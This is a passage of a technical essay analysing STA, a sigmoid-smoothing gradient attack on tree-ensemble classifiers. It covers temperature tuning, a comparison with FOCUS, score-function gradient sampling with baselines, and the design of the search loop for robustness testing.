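The mismatch grows with depth. If an input is three widths on the correct side of every threshold on its path, the correct leaf gets 95% of the weight in a tree with one split, 82% in a tree of depth 4 and 68% in a tree of depth 8. *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (2024), a paper on training trees by gradient descent, also warns that errors in the sigmoid approximation can accumulate in deep trees. STA's random forests had a maximum depth of 4, so the best temperatures for them may be too high for deeper models.

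### The published temperature sweep

Castiglione and colleagues ran the attack at temperatures between 0.001 and 1 on three datasets and plotted the accuracy under attack. Their charts give the best temperature, the one with the lowest accuracy, for each:

| Dataset | Best temperature | Range of the chart's accuracy axis |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.052 | 40% to 65% |
| Adult | 0.105 | 0% to 40% |
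| Breast Cancer | 0.026 | 10% to 40% |

The axes are only a rough guide to the curves, but they suggest that a poorly chosen temperature can lead a tester to underestimate the model's vulnerability by 20 points or more.

Attacks with very low temperatures did badly on all three datasets, which Castiglione and colleagues attribute to nearly saturated sigmoids, as in the 0.01 row above. A temperature of 0.1 usually did better than 0.001. A temperature of 1 did badly on German Credit because changes that fooled the smoothed model no longer fooled the original. The attack would still appear to work well if success were measured on the smoothed model.

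The best values differ by a factor of four, so they can't be treated as constants. The best value probably depends on how far inputs are from the thresholds that matter. For a single split at distance $d$, the slope at the input is steepest when the width is about $0.65d$. A smaller width leaves the input on the flat part of the sigmoid, and a larger one spreads the same rise over a longer distance. By this rule, the published temperatures would best suit thresholds 0.04 to 0.16 standard deviations away. That is plausible for a forest of 100 trees of depth 4, which can have up to 1,500 thresholds. The rule doesn't account for agreement with the original model, so it only gives a starting point for a search.

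Castiglione and colleagues write the grid for their sweep as "10e−3, 10e−2, 10e−1, 1". Read literally, this is 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 1, but they presumably meant 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. None of the three best values is on either grid, so the charts must come from a finer search that the text doesn't describe. They also don't say which budget the charts used, or whether the models were random forests or XGBoost.

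### Where the idea comes from

Sigmoid splits are older than STA. İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın used them in *Soft Decision Trees* (2012) to train a new kind of tree. Each node passes the input to both children, weighting them by a sigmoid of a linear combination of all the features. Gradient descent fits the coefficients of that combination and the leaf values. They grew the tree one node at a time. Random starting coefficients worked relatively poorly, so they started each node from the best hard split and then adjusted it by training.

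On ten regression datasets, the soft trees had significantly lower error than hard trees on six and tied on four, and they always needed fewer nodes (15 against 202 in one case). On ten classification datasets, they did better on three, worse on two and tied on five. İrsoy and colleagues also found that training updates shrink as the tree gets deeper, because each update includes the product of the weights above it. The factor $R_k$ in the attack's gradient has the same effect, so splits near the bottom of a tree tend to contribute less.

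STA makes a soft copy of an ordinary ensemble that has already been trained, keeping its thresholds and leaf values, and uses the copy only to compute gradients, whereas a soft decision tree makes the predictions itself. Castiglione and colleagues present this as the fundamental difference between their approach and soft decision trees, but the idea wasn't new in 2022. *FOCUS* (Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2019) had already replaced every split of a trained ensemble with a sigmoid and run gradient descent on the result.

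Their purpose was to find counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed a decision, such as "with €1,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Computationally, this is almost the same problem as finding a minimal adversarial perturbation. Lucic and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a counterfactual with the extra condition that the new prediction is wrong, and note that either can be used for the other's purpose.

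FOCUS searches for the changed input $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{original model still gives label } y\big] \cdot \tilde{f}(y \mid \bar{\mathbf{x}}) + \beta\, d(\mathbf{x}, \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

where $y$ is the original model's label for the unchanged input $\mathbf{x}$, $\tilde{f}(y \mid \bar{\mathbf{x}})$ is the smoothed model's probability for that label, $d$ is a distance, and $\beta$ sets how much distance matters. The first term stays active until the *original* model's label changes, although its gradient comes from the smoothed one. In the two-tree example, the smoothed label flips at $x_1 = 0.044$, but FOCUS keeps lowering $x_1$ because the original label is still positive. After the original label flips, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the input back towards its starting point. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining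 Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, her doctoral thesis, plots this happening. The average distance grows until every input has a counterfactual, and then it shrinks.

(The notation can cause confusion. In FOCUS, $\sigma$ is the steepness of the sigmoid, so a higher $\sigma$ makes the copy closer to the original, the reverse of STA's temperature. FOCUS also has a $\tau$, but it controls how sharply the combined score favours the leading class.)

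Lucic and colleagues tested FOCUS on four datasets, with single trees, random forests and adaptively boosted trees, an older kind of boosting than XGBoost's. They compared it with random noise and with Feature Tweaking, which goes through each tree, finds the leaves with a different label, and changes the input just enough to reach one of them. These are some of the average Euclidean distances, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1:

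| Data and model | Random noise | Feature Tweaking | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, single tree | 1.638 | 0.120 | 0.133 |
| Credit risk, random forest | 1.647 | 0.210 | 0.186 |
| Credit risk, boosted trees | 1.654 | 0.185 | 0.136 |
| Online shopping, single tree | 0.963 | 0.119 | 0.142 |
| Online shopping, random forest | 1.015 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Online shopping, boosted trees | 0.994 | 0.126 | 0.028 |

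FOCUS beat random noise in all 36 combinations of dataset, model and distance measure. Random noise was a weak baseline, because it was so large relative to the features' range that even the closest of 1,000 samples was usually far away. FOCUS had a significantly shorter average distance than Feature Tweaking in 20 combinations and a longer one in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8.

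Most of the losses were on single trees, where reaching a leaf with another label changes the prediction, so searching leaf by leaf works well. In an ensemble, changing one tree's output may not change the overall label, and on some boosted models Feature Tweaking did not find a counterfactual for every input. But the single-tree results also show a weakness of smoothing. On the shopping data, FOCUS's changes were on average 19% larger than Feature Tweaking's on the same tree. A gradient search that can miss closer examples in a single tree can presumably miss them in an ensemble too.

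A second comparison used DACE, which relies on an exact optimisation solver. The free version of the solver could handle only 6 of the 12 models. FOCUS found significantly closer examples on 5 of those 6 and tied on the other, using a distance that accounts for correlations between features. DACE also found examples for only some inputs, such as 241 of 1,470 on the wine data. However, DACE's objective also penalises inputs that look unlike the training data, so it wasn't designed to minimise only the distance Lucic and colleagues used to score it.

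FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every input in all 42 experiments, but the set-up makes this less remarkable. Lucic and colleagues chose the settings partly for producing a counterfactual for every input, and they counted a counterfactual as a success however far it was from the input. They also removed all categorical features, which avoids one of the harder parts of testing a credit model.

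STA's additions are mostly in how it uses the smoothed model. It scales each split by the feature's standard deviation, limits the search with a percentile budget, adds noise to help the search escape flat regions, and can sample one path per tree to save time. Castiglione and colleagues also tested it on XGBoost models. But STA computes its loss from the smoothed model alone and, unlike FOCUS, does not check the original label during the search. The preprint does not cite FOCUS or compare STA with it, so it provides no evidence about which finds more failures.

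### A procedure for choosing the temperature

The best temperature for testing is the one at which the attack causes the most failures in the original model. A tester can find it as follows:

1. Fix the budget and the rules for valid inputs, and choose a few hundred inputs that the original model classifies correctly.
2. Build the smoothed model at a temperature of 0.001 and compare its scores with the original's. They should match except for inputs very close to a threshold. A mismatch usually means a coding error, such as swapped children. (The preprint's left child is the "above" side, while common tree libraries put that side on the right.)
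3. Run the whole attack at temperatures of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and pass every changed input through the original model.
4. Take the temperature with the lowest accuracy under attack on the original model, then try a few values on either side of it.
5. Repeat this for each budget and each model. A retrained model has different thresholds, so the old temperature may make it look more robust than it is.

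Two diagnostics help explain a bad result. The first is label agreement, the share of inputs that both models label the same way. Lucic and colleagues call this fidelity and report values between 0.70 and 0.95 for the smoothed models that FOCUS used, so an attack can work without near-perfect agreement. But 0.70 may mean little on its own, because if the original model gives 70% of inputs the same label, a copy that gave every input that label would also score 0.70.

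Measuring agreement on the changed inputs is also useful, because the search depends on the two models agreeing there. At a temperature of 0.1, they agree at (0.3, 0.4) but disagree at (0.02, 0.4), near the end of the search.

The second diagnostic is the size of the gradient, including the share of inputs where it is exactly zero. If agreement is high but many gradients are zero, the temperature is too low. If the gradients are usable but most of the changed inputs fool only the smoothed model, the temperature is too high. Neither agreement nor gradient size should be the target, because maximising agreement pushes the temperature towards zero, where the attack has no gradient to follow, and maximising the gradient can produce a smoothed model that no longer resembles the original.

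A tester can combine the results from all six temperatures by counting an input as a failure if any of the six runs succeeded, because every failure confirmed on the original model is real, whichever temperature produced it. The combined accuracy under attack can't be higher than the lowest accuracy from any single run, and may be lower if different inputs need different temperatures. This requires six attacks instead of one, so a fair comparison with another method should either include the time for all six or allow the other method the same number of attempts.

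The temperature can also change during the search, starting high to give a strong gradient and decreasing as the input nears the boundary. *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* describes a similar training method, which repeatedly rescales the sigmoids to bring them closer to hard splits. The final tree predicts with hard splits. Castiglione and colleagues used a fixed temperature, so whether lowering the temperature during an attack would help is an open question.

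Yes-or-no columns may need separate treatment whatever the temperature. Their values are 0 and 1 and the threshold is typically 0.5, so no valid input is close to it. If half the applicants have a "yes", the standard deviation is 0.5, and at a temperature of 0.1 the threshold is 10 widths away. The sigmoid's slope at 0 or 1 is then about 0.0009, compared with 2.5 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 that is right on its threshold. If only 5% have a "yes", the threshold is 23 widths away and the slope is about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. A gradient search will mostly leave these columns unchanged, even if switching one would change the prediction. Raising the temperature enough to fix this would blur the numerical features too much. It is simpler to try the valid category changes one at a time on the original model and run the gradient search on the numerical features.

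## Estimating the gradient by sampling one path per tree

An input to the original model follows one path through each tree, but in the smoothed model it reaches every node with some weight, so the exact gradient depends on every split in the ensemble. STA-Exhaustive, an attack by Castiglione and colleagues, computes this gradient in full. Their faster version, STA-Sampling, picks one random path per tree and estimates the gradient from those paths alone.

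### What the exact gradient costs

A full binary tree of depth $d$ has $2^d - 1$ splits, and a path visits $d$ of them:

| Depth | Splits in the tree | Splits on a path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 32 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 12 | 341 |

These counts assume that the code works up from the leaves and reuses each node's output. Code that multiplies the split weights along each path separately handles 64 weights at depth 4 and 49,152 at depth 12.

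Many real trees are far from full. A tree trained on 1,000 examples can't have more than 999 splits, and a very lopsided tree of depth 12 might have only 12, in which case sampling saves nothing. Sampling should therefore pay when trees are deep and bushy. STA's random forests had a maximum depth of 4, where it avoids at most about three-quarters of the splits. (The preprint reports that sampling was 2 to 8 times faster, and any speed-up beyond 3.75 must come from how the code runs.)

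Soft trees can also save computation without random sampling. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so every input reaches every node. *The Tree Ensemble Layer* (Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sigmoid with a cubic curve that is exactly 0 below a window around the threshold and exactly 1 above it, so the code can skip any branch with zero weight. In the paper's experiments, soft trees with this curve trained more than 10 times faster than existing ones.

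An attack could use the same curve to get a gradient without sampling noise. The drawback is that thresholds outside the window contribute nothing to the gradient, as with a saturated sigmoid. But at the original input, a window that extends one perturbation budget to each side would leave out only thresholds that the attack can't cross. Castiglione and colleagues use only sigmoids.

### The log-derivative trick

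Let $\pi_p(\mathbf{x})$ be the weight of path $p$, the product of its split weights. These path weights add up to 1 over a whole tree, so we can treat them as probabilities. The smoothed output of the tree is then the average leaf value over random walks from the root:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_p \pi_p(\mathbf{x})\, v_p = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi}[v_p]$$

The leaf values don't depend on the input, so differentiating affects only the probabilities:

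$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \tilde{\mathcal{D}} = \sum_p v_p \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \pi_p$$

This sum is not an average over random paths, because the terms $\nabla \pi_p$ aren't probabilities. (They add up to zero.) The log-derivative trick turns it back into one. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi_p = \nabla \pi_p / \pi_p$, which rearranges to

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \pi_p = \pi_p \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log \pi_p$$

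Since $\pi_p$ is a product, its logarithm is a sum over the splits on the path:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log \pi_p = \sum_{l=1}^{|L_p|} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log q^p_l$$

Substituting both gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \tilde{\mathcal{D}} = \sum_p \pi_p\, v_p \sum_{l=1}^{|L_p|} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log q^p_l = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi}\left[ v_p \sum_{l=1}^{|L_p|} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log q^p_l \right]$$

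One random path therefore gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that the average over many repetitions is the exact gradient.

The middle step of Equation 10 in the preprint is wrong. It puts $\nabla \log q$ inside the product over splits instead of in a separate sum. Read literally, that expression multiplies the derivatives of all the splits on a path, so any path that tests more than one feature contributes zero. For Tree A at (0.3, 0.4) with a temperature of 0.1, it would give a derivative of 0.45 with respect to $x_1$, but the correct value is 0.89. The last line of the equation, which describes the sampling, is correct.

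The method is much older than STA. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists three names for it: the score-function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE. The name REINFORCE comes from reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions at random and adjusts its settings to raise the average reward. In a smoothed tree, the turns at each split correspond to the actions, the leaf value to the reward, and the input features to the settings. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) states the same identity for discrete choices like these turns.

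The trick can fail, as Mohamed and colleagues show with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its average is $\theta/2$, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 because changing $\theta$ moves the edge of the range. A smoothed tree avoids this problem because every path has a positive probability at every input. A hard split still has the problem because the probability of taking each side jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold.

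### Walking down the tree

For each tree, the code does the following:

1. Start at the root, with a running total of zero for every feature.
2. At a split on feature $x_j$, compute the weight $q$ of the "above" side. With probability $q$, go to that side and add $(1-q)/(\tau\sigma_j)$ to the total for $x_j$. Otherwise go to the "below" side and subtract $q/(\tau\sigma_j)$.
3. At the leaf, multiply all the totals by the leaf value.
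4. Multiply by the tree's weight $w_t$ and add the result to the ensemble's estimate.

The preprint describes sampling a path as a draw from a multinomial distribution over all the paths. Computing the probabilities of all the paths first would cancel the saving from sampling, but the walk draws from the same distribution without computing them all.

Here are the three possible results for $x_1$ in Tree A, at (0.3, 0.4) with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$:

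| Path | Probability | Leaf value | Total for $x_1$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features above 0 | 0.935 | +1 | +0.474 | +0.47 |
| Only $x_1$ above 0 | 0.017 | −0.5 | +0.474 | −0.24 |
| $x_1$ not above 0 | 0.047 | −1 | −9.526 | +9.53 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.89, which matches the exact derivative, but no single walk gives a value close to that. The standard deviation is 1.93, more than twice the gradient, and about half of the average comes from a path that the walk takes one time in 21.

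The common result also doesn't depend on the leaf on the other side of the threshold. Suppose the leaf for $x_1 \le 0$ held +3 instead of −1. Raising $x_1$ would then lower the score, and the exact derivative would be −0.92, but 93.5% of walks would still give +0.47, which has the wrong sign. The rare walks, at about −28.6, would correct the average, but an attack that took the sign of each single estimate, as FGSM and PGD do, would usually move this feature the wrong way. STA adds the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the size of the rare values affects its steps.

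### Averaging over the ensemble

Castiglione and colleagues say that one sample per tree is enough, and suggest that the many trees in an ensemble average out the noise. For 100 trees similar to Tree A, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 1.93 to 0.19 and the relative error from 216% to 22%. This works even if the trees are highly correlated, as they often are in a forest, because the code draws each path independently.

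The tenfold reduction requires the trees' derivatives to have the same sign. If 55 trees have a derivative of 0.89 and 45 have −0.89, most of the gradient cancels but the noise stays the same, so the ensemble's relative error is 216%, the same as for one tree.

The preprint's evidence that one sample per tree is enough consists of plots comparing the decision surfaces of the exhaustive and sampled versions. These plots are a weak test because the output is much easier to estimate than the gradient. In Tree A, the standard deviation of the sampled leaf value is 0.46, or 53% of the smoothed output. With 100 trees, this falls to 5%, compared with 22% for the gradient. A surface could therefore look accurate in a plot even when the gradient is noisy. The accuracy of the finished attack is better evidence, and it was similar for the two versions.

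Boosted trees may benefit less from averaging because their contributions are so unequal. In *DART*, Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015) measured the average output of each tree in a boosted ensemble trained on CT scans. The 100th tree's average output was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the first's. Shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree's output by a constant (0.1 here), reduced the gap to about 4 orders of magnitude. If the trees' gradients also shrank by 4 orders of magnitude over 100 trees, at a constant ratio from one tree to the next, averaging would reduce the relative error by a factor of about 4.6, as it would for 22 equal trees, instead of the factor of 10 expected for 100 equal trees.

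That calculation is rough because a tree's average output doesn't measure the size of its gradient. Part of the first tree's output is a constant added to every prediction. This constant has zero gradient, but it still adds noise to the estimate, for a reason explained below. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach also found that later trees mostly affect a few inputs, so the number of trees that matter probably varies a lot between inputs.

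Sampling several paths per tree reduces the noise. With $n$ paths, the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so four paths halve it. But the computation grows in proportion to $n$, and in shallow trees it soon exceeds what the exact gradient requires. Reaching a relative error of 10% with 100 trees like Tree A takes about five paths per tree. If the trees had a depth of 4, five paths would visit 20 splits in each, while the exact gradient needs only 15. At depth 12, five paths visit 60 of up to 4,095 splits, which leaves room for more samples, although deeper trees may well need them.

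A long search also does some of this averaging if each step moves the input only slightly, because successive steps then estimate nearly the same gradient and their errors partly cancel. Castiglione and colleagues consider the randomness an advantage because it makes the search cover more of the input space. This is plausible, but a tester who wants random exploration can add randomness to an exact gradient and control the amount.

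### Noise at low temperatures

Lowering the temperature makes the gradient smaller and also harder to estimate. For $x_1$ in Tree A:

| Temperature | Exact derivative | Chance of reaching the leaf for $x_1 \le 0$ | Standard deviation | Walks needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25% | 0.99 | 10,000 |
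| 0.1 | 0.89 | 4.7% | 1.93 | 470 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 27% | 0.93 | 71 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 43% | 0.31 | 82 |

At a temperature of 0.05, the walk reaches the important leaf about once in 400 attempts, and when it does, the estimate is close to 20. At 0.01, the walk will in practice never reach that leaf, so sampling gives almost no useful gradient, even in code that avoids rounding.

So the best temperature is probably higher for STA-Sampling than for STA-Exhaustive, particularly with few trees. A tester should tune the two separately, because a temperature chosen for STA-Exhaustive may make STA-Sampling look weaker than it is.

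### Subtracting a baseline

The other standard remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the leaf value:

$$(v_p - b) \sum_{l=1}^{|L_p|} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log q^p_l$$

Subtracting $b$ adds no bias. The average of the sum over random paths is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the subtracted part averages to zero for any value of $b$.

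Adding 5 to every leaf of Tree A doesn't change the exact gradient, but it raises the standard deviation of the estimate for $x_1$ from 1.93 to 8.7. A baseline of 5 would remove the increase. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) recommends always using at least one simple variance-reduction method with the score-function estimator. Castiglione and colleagues mention repeated sampling but no baseline.

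The best constant is easy to derive. As *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) explains, the variance is the average squared estimate minus the square of the average estimate, and only the first of these depends on $b$. If $s_p$ is the sum of the log-gradients for one feature, minimising the average of $(v_p - b)^2 s_p^2$ gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v_p\, s_p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s_p^2]}$$

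This is an average of the leaf values in which paths with large log-gradients count most. For a single two-way choice it takes a simpler form, which Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit to a 1990 result by Dayan:

$$b^* = q \cdot (\text{average value below}) + (1 - q) \cdot (\text{average value above})$$

The probabilities are swapped, so the less likely side gets the larger weight. At the root of Tree A, this gives $0.953 \times (-1) + 0.047 \times 0.973 \approx -0.91$. The standard deviation for $x_1$ falls from 1.93 to 0.09, because a walk now gives nearly the same estimate whichever side of the root it takes. The remaining noise comes from the second split, where the walk may end at +1 or −0.5.

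Subtracting the more obvious baseline, the tree's average output of 0.88, raises the standard deviation here to 3.8. This happens because the common path's estimate shrinks almost to zero while the rare path's nearly doubles.

A common method draws several samples and uses the average value of the others as the baseline for each one. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, derive the exact variance of this leave-one-out estimator. For Tree A with 10 paths, their formula gives a standard deviation of 1.21, compared with 0.61 without a baseline. Han and Hu note that the mean is the best constant baseline only when the value and the squared log-gradient are uncorrelated. In Tree A they are strongly correlated, because the leaf with the lowest value also has the largest log-gradient.

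(Weaver and Tao prove that the average reward becomes optimal in the limit for tasks that continue indefinitely and count distant rewards fully. A walk of a few splits with one value at the end isn't such a task.)

$b^*$ is complicated to use in practice. The best value depends on the feature (for $x_2$ in Tree A, it is −0.47), and computing it exactly means visiting the whole tree to get the average output on each side of a split.

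An approximation would avoid the second problem. The tester can run the training data through the original model once, store the average output on each side of every split, and use these averages in the swapped formula to give each split its own baseline. The estimate stays unbiased because the log-gradient of a node's split still averages to zero once the walk has reached that node. Neither the preprint nor the work on baselines tests this on tree ensembles, so a tester should compare it with plain sampling before relying on it.

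With random forests whose leaves hold class probabilities, the choice of class can have a similar effect without extra computation. If Tree A's leaves are rescaled to positive-class probabilities of 1, 0.25 and 0, the estimate for $x_1$ has a relative error of 25%. With the negative-class probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, the error is about 450%. The two exact gradients are equal and opposite, so an attack on this tree could either lower the positive probability or raise the negative one, but the gradient of the positive probability is far easier to estimate.

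A baseline is the simplest control variate, a quantity with a known average that is correlated with the estimate. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a control variate whose correlation with the estimate is $\rho$ can at best reduce the variance to $1 - \rho^2$ of its original value. A correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance, or 44% of the standard deviation. *REBAR* (2017) uses a smooth copy of a discrete random model as its control variate, which reduces the noise without biasing the estimate of the discrete model's gradient. In STA, the attack follows the gradient of the smooth copy itself.

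### What the estimate is unbiased for

Castiglione and colleagues describe their estimate as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed model's output, and this is correct. But their attack follows the gradient of a loss, $\mathcal{J}$, which by the chain rule is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}'(\tilde{f})\, \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \tilde{f}$$

If the code estimates $\tilde{f}$ from the same sampled paths, the product of the two estimates is generally biased, because the slope of the loss isn't a linear function of the score and because sharing paths correlates the errors in the two factors.

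For Tree A alone, with the logistic loss and a positive label, the exact loss gradient is −0.26 for $x_1$ and −0.07 for $x_2$. With one path, the average estimate is −0.45 for $x_1$ and −0.10 for $x_2$. These are 71% and 32% too large, so the gradient's direction changes as well as its length. Sampling more paths reduces this bias if the code averages the scores and the gradients separately before multiplying them. Averaging loss gradients computed from single paths reduces the random variation but not the bias. In a large ensemble, the sampled score is usually closer to the exact one, so the bias should be smaller.

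A tester can avoid it by attacking the score directly. With two classes, the attack can lower $y\tilde{f}$, which is linear in the score. With more than two, it can lower the difference between the correct class's score and the score of one chosen incorrect class. Computing $\tilde{f}$ exactly also works, but it requires visiting every node.

The exact gradient of a smoothed tree is available, so sampling can at best save time. The tester can measure the sampling error by computing both the exact and the estimated gradient for a few hundred inputs and comparing their directions. For other programs, sampling sometimes improves accuracy too. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) compares ways of smoothing programs with if-else branches, and reports that a sampling estimator often gave significantly more accurate gradients than a deterministic one,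 which depended on strong assumptions about the program.

None of this makes the estimate unbiased for the original model, but a perfect estimate of that model's zero gradient would be useless anyway.

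## Running the gradient search and checking its results

The smoothed model's gradient, exact or sampled, gives the search a direction. The attack then moves the input, keeps it within the budget and checks the result on the original model. Castiglione and colleagues describe only some of these steps, so a tester has to choose how to do the rest.

### The search loop

This procedure attacks one input $\mathbf{x}$ that the original model classifies correctly:

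1. Compute each feature's allowed interval from the percentile budget, and keep the intervals fixed.
2. Start at $\mathbf{x}$. On later attempts, start at a random point inside the intervals.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the smoothed model.
4. Move each feature one step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Add random noise to one feature.
6. If a feature has left its interval, return it to the nearest end.
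7. Make a copy, round its whole-number features to permitted values, and run it through the original model. If the label has changed, save the copy. (Rounding the working input itself would cancel any step smaller than half a unit.)
8. Stop on success. Otherwise go back to step 3, or to step 2 once the attempt has used all its steps.

The published update for steps 3 and 4 is

$$\mathbf{x}^{(i+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(i)} + \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J}(\tilde{f}, \mathbf{x}^{(i)}, y)$$

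The preprint doesn't specify a step size, the number of steps, or how the search returns an input to the allowed range.

The update overshoots if it is coded as printed. In the two-tree example, with the logistic loss and a temperature of 0.1, the first update moves (0.3, 0.4) to about (0.0006, 0.31), which flips the smoothed label but not the original label. The second update moves $x_1$ to −2.69, about ten times as far from its starting value as necessary.

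Features with different units make this worse. Suppose income has a standard deviation of \$50,000, the used share of a credit limit has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the loss rises by 0.3 per standard deviation of either feature. The update would change income by \$0.000006 and the credit share by 1.2, which is more than the share's whole range. Castiglione and colleagues may have rescaled the features or the gradient in their code, but they don't mention it.

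The simplest remedy is to use only the gradient's sign and give each feature its own step size. Percentile points are a convenient unit because the budget already uses them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable schedule for a PGD attack. It takes 50 steps, starting at a quarter of the budget and halving the step size every 10 steps, so the last 10 steps are each 1/64 of the budget. A feature can move up to 4.8 times the budget in total, enough to cross its interval twice. With a percentile budget of 0.2 (20 percentile points), the steps shrink from 5 percentile points to about 0.3.

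Sign steps of 0.1 solve the two-tree example in three moves:

| Step | Input | Smoothed score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0, 0.1) | −0.40 | −1.2 |

The smoothed score falls throughout the search, but the original score doesn't change until the last step. The label flips at a distance of 0.3, which is exactly the smallest distance that can flip it. This is partly luck, since steps of 0.08 would overshoot and give 0.32.

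Rounding can also leave a feature just short of the threshold. In 32-bit arithmetic, subtracting 0.1 from 0.3 three times leaves about 0.000000015, which is still above the threshold, so the original label stays positive. A tester who wants the smallest change should set the feature to the threshold, or to the next representable number on the other side, and query the original model again.

The search also moved $x_2$ by 0.3 unnecessarily. After a successful attack, the code can restore the features to their original values one at a time and keep each restoration that preserves the new label. Here $x_2$ returns to 0.4, which shows that the change in $x_1$ was enough to change the label.

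### Flat regions and injected noise

The smoothed surface is almost flat far from every threshold, so the published update barely moves the input there. Sign steps usually solve this, but they can still go the wrong way. Castiglione and colleagues point out that the shortest route to the other label may first go against the gradient.

Their solution is to add noise to each update:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(i+1)} = (1 \pm \boldsymbol\xi)\,\mathbf{x}^{(i)} + \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J}(\tilde{f}, \mathbf{x}^{(i)}, y)$$

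At each step, the code picks one feature $j$ at random and draws $\xi_j$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread that depends on a setting $\lambda$. The other entries of $\boldsymbol\xi$ are zero. The preprint doesn't report the value of $\lambda$.

The noise multiplies the feature, so larger values change more. Castiglione and colleagues intend this to account for each feature's scale, but a feature's size can be a poor guide to how much it varies. Noise of 10% changes an income of \$40,000 by about \$4,000, which is reasonable, but it changes the year 2020 by about 200 years.

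Multiplicative noise can't change a feature whose value is zero, which in credit data could include missed payments, capital gains and every yes-or-no column set to "no". The noise also rarely changes a feature's sign. In the two-tree example, the thresholds that matter are both at zero, so with a standard deviation of 0.1, crossing one in a single step would require a draw ten standard deviations from the mean. Drawing the chosen feature's new value at random from its allowed interval would avoid both problems.

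A search that changes one feature at a time can miss smaller adversarial perturbations, because a leaf usually depends on several features together. It does suit the individual splits, since each tests a single feature and so creates a boundary perpendicular to one axis. Zhang and colleagues tried a search that starts from an adversarial example and moves one feature at a time to bring it closer to the original input. On images of digits, its average Euclidean perturbation was 0.229, compared with 0.081 for a slower search that could change several features at once. STA is less prone to this problem because its gradient step moves all the features together.

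Castiglione and colleagues compared STA-Exhaustive with and without noise. These are the accuracies under attack, in percent, at a budget of 0.2:

| Data and model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, XGBoost | 42.49 | 36.28 |
| German Credit, random forest | 45.80 | 44.30 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Adult, random forest | 7.09 | 7.04 |
| Breast Cancer, XGBoost | 7.73 | 7.56 |
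| Breast Cancer, random forest | 7.62 | 6.21 |

Across all three budgets, noise lowered the accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons and the other 3 were ties, but the only large drops were on German Credit. The 6-point drop there is smaller than the standard deviations across the three folds (8.35 and 9.38 points), though much of that spread may come from differences between the folds that affect both versions equally. The preprint doesn't give the fold-by-fold differences needed to check this, so its description of the improvement as "remarkable" is too strong.

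It's also unclear whether the preprint's main results used noise. In those results, STA-Exhaustive has an accuracy of 42.29% for the first model in the table, which is close to the figure without noise.

### Restarts and stopping

STA always starts at the original input, so if following the gradient from there fails to find an adversarial example, only the noise can change the search's path. Random restarts are the usual alternative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of recommendations for testing neural networks, reports that at least 10 random starting points work well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that attacking each input several times can raise the success rate by 10% or more.

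Extra steps don't always substitute for restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that lengthening an attack on an image classifier to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%. The restart test used only 1,000 images, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Restarts can also make an attack look effective when its gradient is useless. In the two-tree example with a budget of 0.35, a random starting point already has the other label about 7% of the time. Ten random starts would therefore produce at least one success in 52% of runs, even if the gradient were zero everywhere. To account for such chance successes, Nassiri and colleagues compare their attack with random noise of the same size and report the difference, which is positive in most of their settings. If the attack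 uses restarts, the random comparison needs the same number of attempts.

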